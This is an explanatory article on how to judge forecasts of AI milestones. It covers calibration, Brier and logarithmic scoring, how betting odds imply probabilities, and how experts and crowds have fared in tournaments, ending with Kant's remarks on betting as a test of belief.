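# Expert predictions of AI milestones and betting as a test of belief

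## What do calibration and betting odds measure?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often concern milestones, which are specific things that an AI system will or will not have done by a stated date, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or writing a research paper that a good journal accepts. Researchers, company executives and amateur forecasters publish these predictions, and a few of them bet money on the result. A bet can show that a forecaster believes the prediction, but only a long record of forecasts can show whether the forecaster's confidence deserves trust.

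A recent example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for some 160 years. In October 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said that the problem needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050", as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Thirty-five days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted it.

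We can ask whether the event in Tao's remark happened, whether he believed what he said, and whether his confidence across many such remarks matches the outcomes. The proof bears directly only on the first question.

Whether a milestone has been reached depends on the written resolution criteria, and reasonable people write them differently. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, on which traders stake points instead of cash, requires a proof that has passed peer review and appeared in a prestigious journal. A proof that exists only as checked Lean code does not yet meet that standard. The question also has separate answers for "AI Model" and "Human-AI Collaboration", and Alpöge says that he guided the early work and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Someone who had predicted "an AI will prove it" could claim to have been right or admit to having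 been wrong on the same facts. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports a similar difficulty at the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof. Its president said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to pay.

A forecast is sincere if it matches what the forecaster believes, whether or not it turns out to be right. In *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, Murphy (1993) called this match "consistency". He used "quality" for the match between the forecast and the weather. A forecast can have either without the other. If a meteorologist privately expects sunshine but announces rain to be on the safe side, the forecast is inconsistent, but it may still rain. Since nobody can inspect a private judgement, the practical test of sincerity is whether people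 act on the probabilities they state. A bet tests this through the stake, which is the money the bettor loses if wrong.

Tao's remark also shows how much a single date leaves out. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* gives a stronger version, in which no solution could be expected before 2050. "Maybe 2050" is a guess at a date, whereas "not before 2050" comes close to ruling out every earlier year, and neither includes a probability. An arrival-date forecast is more informative because it gives the probability that a milestone is reached by each of several dates, such as 3% by the end of 2026, 20% by 2035 and 50% by 2050 (invented numbers, not Tao's). Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, pointed to 2035. To judge those users, we would need to know whether they put 1% or 15% on a proof in 2026, which can't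 be worked out from that date alone.

### Calibration

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. The table shows eighty hypothetical forecasts by one person about AI milestones, sorted by stated probability.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
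|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

This person is perfectly calibrated at 10% and nearly so at 30%, but overconfident when they think something is likely. Eleven of their 70% predictions came true instead of the fourteen needed for perfect calibration, and fifteen of their 90% predictions came true instead of eighteen.

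A forecaster whose predictions come true less often than expected may just have been unlucky. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 predictions at 70% will see 11 or fewer come true about 11% of the time. If the same shortfall held over 200 predictions, with 110 coming true instead of the expected 140, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. In *Overconfidence*, the psychologist Plous says that a reliable assessment of calibration takes hundreds of judgements, and that it makes little sense to speak of calibration for a single judgement.

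The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the twenty outcomes as independent, like coin tosses. AI milestones are correlated. One year of unexpectedly fast progress might bring an olympiad medal, a famous proof and a publishable paper together, and a forecaster who expected a slow year would miss all three for the same reason. Those misses are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

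Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance and it happens. A calibrated forecaster should see this about once in every ten such forecasts, so the outcome does not refute them. If it had not happened, that would not have vindicated them either, since a person who said 40% would also have found the failure unsurprising. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can fail outright on one event. The outcome is still evidence for comparing forecasts. A rival who had said 60% gave the event six times the probability, so an onlooker who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour the rival's forecast by six to one. But this comparison does not measure how often events happen when either person gives them a 10% or 60% chance.

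People often use "calibrated" more loosely than this. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as writing that he was "not correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models". He meant that he had misjudged the models, which doesn't show whether he is calibrated in the strict sense.

Averages can also hide poor calibration. Plous describes a person whose average confidence is 80% and who is right 80% of the time. That person may have said 60% on half the questions and 100% on the other half, and been right 80% of the time on each half. They would then have been underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second, with the two errors cancelling in the average. The table therefore has a row for each level of confidence.

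### Scoring a forecast

A table of frequencies needs many forecasts at each probability level. To compare forecasters on a shorter or more varied list, one can score each forecast and average the scores. The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, introduced a slightly different form in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those commonly used today.

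The Brier score for a 10% forecast is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. For the same 10% forecast, it is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30, and again lower is better. The two scores differ most when forecasters are extremely confident, as these figures show for an event that happened.

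| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.05% | 0.999 | 7.60 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The fourth row is a real forecast. Zvi reports that Claude put the chance of a successful proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and labelled anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the event happens, that forecast is only a little worse than a forecast of 10% under the Brier score, but more than three times as bad under the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of good forecasts could offset. Which score is right depends on the consequences of an error. The logarithmic score is more suitable for someone who would act differently on a chance of one in ten than on one in two thousand, because the Brier score barely distinguishes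 them.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will score 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.09. A single score of 0.81 may therefore come from a very good forecaster, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

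### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Brier examined ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On Brier's doubled scale, this constant forecast scores 0.42. The actual forecasts, which gave high probabilities on some occasions and low ones on others, scored better, at 0.19. Brier concluded that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the extremes, provided that they match what happens. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the high probabilities were too high, since it rained in only half of the cases given a probability of 80% or more.

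The same thing happens with the invented AI forecasts. Of the eighty milestones, 35 came true, or about 44%. Suppose a second forecaster had given each milestone a 44% chance. This forecaster would be calibrated, unlike the first, as the table showed. Yet the first forecaster, despite being overconfident, has the better average Brier score, 0.200 compared with 0.246.

One can see why by splitting the average score into three parts:

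Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

- Uncertainty depends only on the events: it is the overall frequency times its complement, here 0.4375 × 0.5625 = 0.246.
- Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated the likely from the unlikely. It is the average squared distance between each row's observed frequency and the overall frequency, here 0.058.
- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, here 0.012.

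The first forecaster scores 0.246 − 0.058 + 0.012 = 0.200. The second scores 0.246, because they have no miscalibration and no resolution. Resolution is harder to fake than calibration because it requires knowing which milestones are close and which are far off. When an expert's record looks well calibrated, a reader therefore also needs to know how often their forecasts departed from the base rate.

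### From odds to a probability

Bettors quote odds where forecasters quote percentages, and it is easy to get the conversion backwards. An event with a 75% chance of happening has a 25% chance of not happening, so the odds in its favor are 75 to 25, or 3:1.

Suppose someone bets against a milestone and risks 750 dollars to win 250. These are the three-to-one terms on which Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not be writing papers on a level with the year's best by 2030. Call the probability that the milestone is reached *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the doubter gains 250 dollars, and with probability *p* the doubter loses 750. The expected gain is

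250 × (1 − *p*) − 750 × *p* = 250 − 1000*p*

which is zero when *p* is 0.25. At 10% the doubter expects to gain 150 dollars. At 30% the doubter expects to lose 50.

The shortcut is to divide one's own stake by the sum of both stakes. This gives the implied probability of the outcome one is betting *on*, which is the probability at which the bet breaks even. The doubter stakes 750 out of 1000, so the bet breaks even if there is a 75% chance that the milestone is missed. The opponent's stake of 250 gives the equivalent figure, a 25% chance that it is reached. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus make this calculation for their own wager. Remmelt puts up 5,000 dollars against 25,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5 divided by 30, or 16.67%.

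If both sides of a bet care only about the expected money, their acceptance gives a lower bound on one side's probability and an upper bound on the other's. Remmelt's acceptance shows that he thinks a crash is more likely than 16.67%, and Marcus's shows that he thinks it is less likely, but neither shows by how much. Remmelt's estimate could be 18% or 80%.

Betting odds can fall between the two sides' beliefs, as a commenter showed under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post about a wager between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on an olympiad gold medal. In the commenter's play-money example, the two sides put the probability at 8% and 16%, and the commenter chose odds of 9:1 because they were roughly in the middle. The doubter stakes 333 points against the believer's 37, so the break-even probability is 10%, which matches neither side's forecast. Each side still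 expects a profit based on its own forecast, about 7 points for the doubter and 22 for the believer.

Further offers can tighten the bounds. Someone who will risk 750 dollars to win 250 but refuses to risk 900 to win 100 has turned down a bet that breaks even at a 10% chance of losing. If belief alone explains the refusal, they put their chance of losing between 10% and 25%. A single bet rarely comes with that information. Zvi reports that Litt also lost a bet at even odds that no proof of the Riemann hypothesis would arrive by the end of 2026. Taking the bet showed that he put the chance of a proof below 50%. He lost the same amount of money whether he thought the chance was 49% or 1%, but his Brier score on the event would be 0.26 in the first case, close to the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and 0.98 in the second.

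## How well have experts predicted when AI milestones would arrive?

### Scoring a date

Even a perfect forecaster will look too cautious if we check a list of predicted dates in the natural way, by waiting for each milestone and seeing how far off the prediction was.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert can seem to have expected slower progress if we check only the milestones reached so far. Suppose the expert gives each of twenty milestones a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so that each median date is ten years away. After five years, about five milestones have arrived, as the forecast implied, and all of them came before their median dates. The other fifteen are left out because they have no arrival dates to compare, so the expert seems to have expected slower progress every time. No milestone can arrive later than its median date until ten years have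 passed, so the list will include only early arrivals until then.

The remedy is to fix a date in advance and score every milestone on that date, whether or not it has arrived. After five years, five of the twenty milestones have arrived, which matches the expert's 25% forecast. Each arrival gets a Brier score of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 and each of the other fifteen milestones gets (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625, for an average of 0.1875, where lower is better. The average for the five arrivals alone would be 0.5625, more than twice the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Scoring the same list again each following year and averaging the results tests the whole arrival-date forecast instead of one point on it, although the yearly scores for a single milestone are far from independent.

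Many AI forecasts instead concern a quantity on a fixed date, usually the best score on a benchmark (a set of test problems that developers use to compare models). These questions resolve on that date however well the models have done, so disappointing results are counted too. If a forecaster is calibrated, the actual score should be above their median half of the time and above their 90th percentile one time in ten.

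### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters (people with accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

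Four of the outcomes were advances in AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

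| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Every score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that a person would get by always saying 50%, but 0.25 is too strict a standard for the three benchmarks. Participants gave ranges of possible benchmark scores, and the institute later looked up the probability of the result that the models reached, so the event being scored had always happened. If the percentages mean "the chance of doing at least this well", a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the average Brier score would be one third. On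 the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged 0.77 and the experts 0.50, both worse than one third.

The olympiad question has a different problem because it asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it could resolve this early only because an AI system had won one. Questions about milestones that AI systems have not reached are still open, and forecasters who expected slow progress may do well on those. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual work. If he does not, the superforecasters will have the better score on that question.

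Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

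The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the two rules partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would have missed the olympiad medal. The results therefore don't show that extending a trend line predicts AI better than experts do.

The participants underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology, so their AI errors did not simply reflect pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected 3.50 dollars, but it cost 7.50 dollars. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than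 the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect more from new technology.

### Four misses with one cause

How strongly do the four AI results count against the superforecasters? If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

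That is about 1 in 32,000, and few people would keep trusting a forecaster after a miss that unlikely. But all four results came from large language models, and whatever made those models improve faster than expected would have raised all four at once. At the other extreme, if a single cause determined all four results, so that an olympiad medal always came with high scores on the three benchmarks, the chance of all four would be the chance of the medal, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but a good forecaster could make one like it in a career.

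The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the groups. The experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four outcomes would happen if they were independent, and 8.6% if they had a single common cause. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1 in the first case, but by less than 4 to 1 in the second. The correct ratio is somewhere between, but nobody can calculate it from the published probabilities, because participants forecast each outcome separately and did not say how likely a high MMLU score would be if the MATH score turned out to be high.

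More benchmarks would not solve this. Twenty mathematics and language tests over the same three years might provide little more information than four, since all of them tested the same models. Forecasts from different periods are more informative, and so are forecasts of developments that better language models do not directly cause.

### Crowds with prizes

In August 2021, the research group that built the MATH benchmark opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had predicted about that level, 52%, for 2025.

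The other three forecasts for the same day were closer. The crowd expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. It expected 73.0% on a video-recognition test, and the result was 75.3%. It expected 70.4% on a test of whether image classifiers withstand images designed to mislead them, and the result was 66.6%. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would have two or more such misses only about 5% of the time if the four outcomes were independent, but MATH and MMLU again share a cause.

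The contest's low pay and restrictive entry form can't account for the whole error. The prize pool was 5,000 dollars per benchmark, spread over four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, or about 20 dollars per person per question. The website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But the organiser had separately paid about 2,500 dollars to a team of forecasters with a strong record, who worked without that limit. They had forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their range.

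The forecasters also had some bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Forecasting for a fixed date avoids the bias of scoring only milestones that have arrived, but when progress comes in jumps, moving that date by a single day can still change the outcome a great deal.

Earlier crowd forecasts had looked more accurate. Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that compiles statistics on AI, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. That is better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, but how much skill it shows depends on how many of the events happened. If only 18% of them had, someone who said 18% every time would have scored about the same.

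A later tournament on Metaculus shows that an overall average can hide opposite errors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019, with questions looking six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true value fell. Unbiased forecasts should give evenly spread percentiles, and a statistical test found no departure from an even spread across all 69 questions.

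When he separated the questions by subject, however, he found that the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though chance could explain that error.

The forecasts were not very informative either. On a logarithmic scale where a completely flat forecast scores zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. About 30% did worse than the flat forecast. Prieto checked whether any of the biggest errors were near misses, where a paper had come out just before the deadline, and found none. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th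 and the 50th.

He also doubts that we can learn much about AI from the overestimated quantities. One was the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. These mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that AI training relies on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on when conferences are held than on how much the field is growing.

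### A year that forecasters mostly got right

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
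| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

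These benchmark forecasts were far better than those from 2021 and 2022. Four of the five results were above the median forecast and one was below. If each result were equally likely to be above or below the median, at least four would be above it about 19% of the time, so these results give little evidence of bias.

The organisers recruited an unusual group of respondents, mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such a group will predict well in a year when progress is rapid. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

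Some respondents also had a helpful starting point, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, so other respondents had to predict the jump without seeing the new scores.

Even people known for predicting fast progress have sometimes overestimated it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, reports its members' results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One member did worst on the question about SWE-bench Verified, and two others did worst on the one about RE-Bench. All three had expected higher scores than the models achieved.

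Revenue came to nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey's baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct baseline, the growth they assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

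Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its own models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category. When a forecast depends on a company's own rating scale, the company can change the resolution criteria without meaning to affect anyone's score.

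Some milestones did not arrive by the date forecasters were asked about. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved "No". Such outcomes rarely make the news, which is another reason to score complete lists of predictions.

### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored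 33%, so under the institute's rules the 2026 question must resolve at 33% or higher.

Experts forecast a score of 14% for 2030, and GPT-5.2 passed it within weeks. Their forecast was too low on the question as written, but the evidence that they misjudged the models' programming ability is weaker. A reader commented on Forecasting Research Institute's page that the test had only fifteen problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. The 14% forecast amounted to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

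A few months later the panel forecast how long a software task AI systems could complete, as measured by the organisation METR. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The best model could then do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question asks for the longest time reached during the year, so the outcome can't be lower than that. The public's median was therefore already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above the result with more than seven months of the year left.

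In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and if the proof by Alpöge and Claude meets the panel's criteria, the milestone arrived about fourteen years before that date. The 60% forecast would then have a Brier score of only 0.16. As with the Metaculus date for a proof, the published figure doesn't show how likely the experts thought such an early arrival was. Like the five milestones on the list of twenty, this one is also being discussed because it arrived.

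A smaller but more complete set of forecasts comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 its author published ten for the year, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%, and in August reviewed all ten in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had clearly achieved two of the likelier five by finishing Pokémon games without special training and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, where several systems earned full marks. They had probably also produced a passable visual novel, a simple kind of story game. Nobody had clearly shown an AI system organising a child's birthday party or making a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request.

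None of the five less likely milestones had clearly been reached. The closest was an AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided.

The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count alone doesn't establish this. About 60% of the days between the forecast and 31 December had passed by mid-August. If each milestone due to arrive in 2026 was equally likely to arrive on any of those days, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 2.4 of the likelier five and 0.6 of the other five by then, or 3 altogether. There were actually two clear successes and two debatable ones. Because models keep improving during the year, more milestones should arrive towards its end, so 3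 is probably too high and the author may be right. But ten forecasts are too few to tell, and they can't be scored fairly until 31 December.

### What surveys of researchers can show

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. This collection has the opposite bias to a list of milestones reached, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed was therefore wrong, and any correct ones could not yet be confirmed.

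The largest recent collections of expert predictions come from the research group AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents gave very different dates for two similar outcomes, depending on how the question was worded. One was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a difference of 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked.

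Part of that gap may be reasonable, because respondents could take an occupation to involve more than the tasks that make it up. Differences between answers to the same question are harder to defend. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the probability that a milestone arrives by a given year, and others for the year by which its arrival reaches a given probability. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years.

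AI Impacts' own researchers take this as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they point out that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. They also cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates, and the gap between differently worded versions reached nearly a factor of a million. People with a settled probability in mind would not change it that much because of an example.

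Medians also hide how much respondents disagree, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2047" matches the view of hardly any individual expert. In AI Impacts' data, the middle half of the experts put the chance of automating all tasks by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

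The surveys are better at showing changes of opinion, provided the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13 years, and the median for full automation by 48. This shows that researchers had been surprised, or at least impressed, by what happened in between, but not that the new dates are more accurate.

Careful forecasters can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is 99% sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

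Forecasting has become an AI milestone, and whether AI systems have reached it depends on how the milestone is worded. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, though chance could easily explain the small margin. Someone who predicted that AI would match the best forecasters by the end of 2026 therefore has a good claim to be right, but the evidence does not yet show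 that AI beats them.

### Horizon and type of question

Over short periods, forecasts show little sign of getting worse the further ahead they are made. Prieto found no relation between a question's score and the time left until it resolved, for periods from under a year to about two years. The Hypermind crowd was wrong about MATH by a factor of four at ten months, while the AI Digest's respondents came within a point on FrontierMath a year ahead. Over such periods, accuracy seems to depend more on whether a breakthrough comes between the forecast and the deadline than on how far apart they are.

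Almost no longer-range forecasts can be scored yet. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-range forecasts are more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, so the results so far don't support either the more worried or the less worried participants.

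The type of question matters more. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, language and programming, and overestimated the growth in AI-related computing power, publications and public concern. Prieto considers the explanation that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The 2025 revenue figures count against a simple version of this explanation, since customers paid nearly twice as much as the forecasters expected.

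Forecasters' record on benchmarks may not carry over to larger questions. A forecast can be scored only if someone can write down exactly what would count as success, and *Planned Obsolescence* notes that tasks which are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI systems. Developers can train a model against a clear target. "Solve problem 6" is a clear target, while "organise a wedding for a hundred guests" is much vaguer. Forecasters who underestimated progress on the first kind of task could be about right on the second, or could overestimate it.

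Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with AI progress over the preceding eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI researchers somewhat less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had expected progress sooner than it came, and only by a little. He suggests that when they said six months, readers should have expected six to eighteen months.

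That rule fits the period he drew it from, but anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. The groups could have ranked differently over another period. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which Prieto cites, found weak evidence that the forecasts had overestimated progress. A reader who corrected for that by moving every date later would have entered 2022 with even worse forecasts for MATH.

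## Why would risking money show what someone believes?

Forecasters need years to build a record that anyone can score, and most people who make predictions about AI don't have one. A listener who wants to know right away whether someone means a prediction can use the traditional test and offer them a bet.

### Kant's ducats

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A824/B852), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual way to tell conviction from "mere persuasion". In the passage, which Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011) reprints, a man asserts something so confidently that he seems to have forgotten he could be wrong, but he hesitates when somebody offers him a bet. Sometimes he proves to be "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten" (a ducat was a coin containing about 3.5 grams of gold). Kant adds that if the man imagined staking the happiness of his whole life, he would discover that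 his belief did not go that far.

Just before this, Kant describes a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing the disease. The doctor judges from the symptoms that it is consumption and treats the patient for it, aware that a colleague might judge better. Kant calls this a pragmatic belief, one that a person acts on while knowing it may be false. Such beliefs vary in strength, and the bet is a way of finding out how strong they are.

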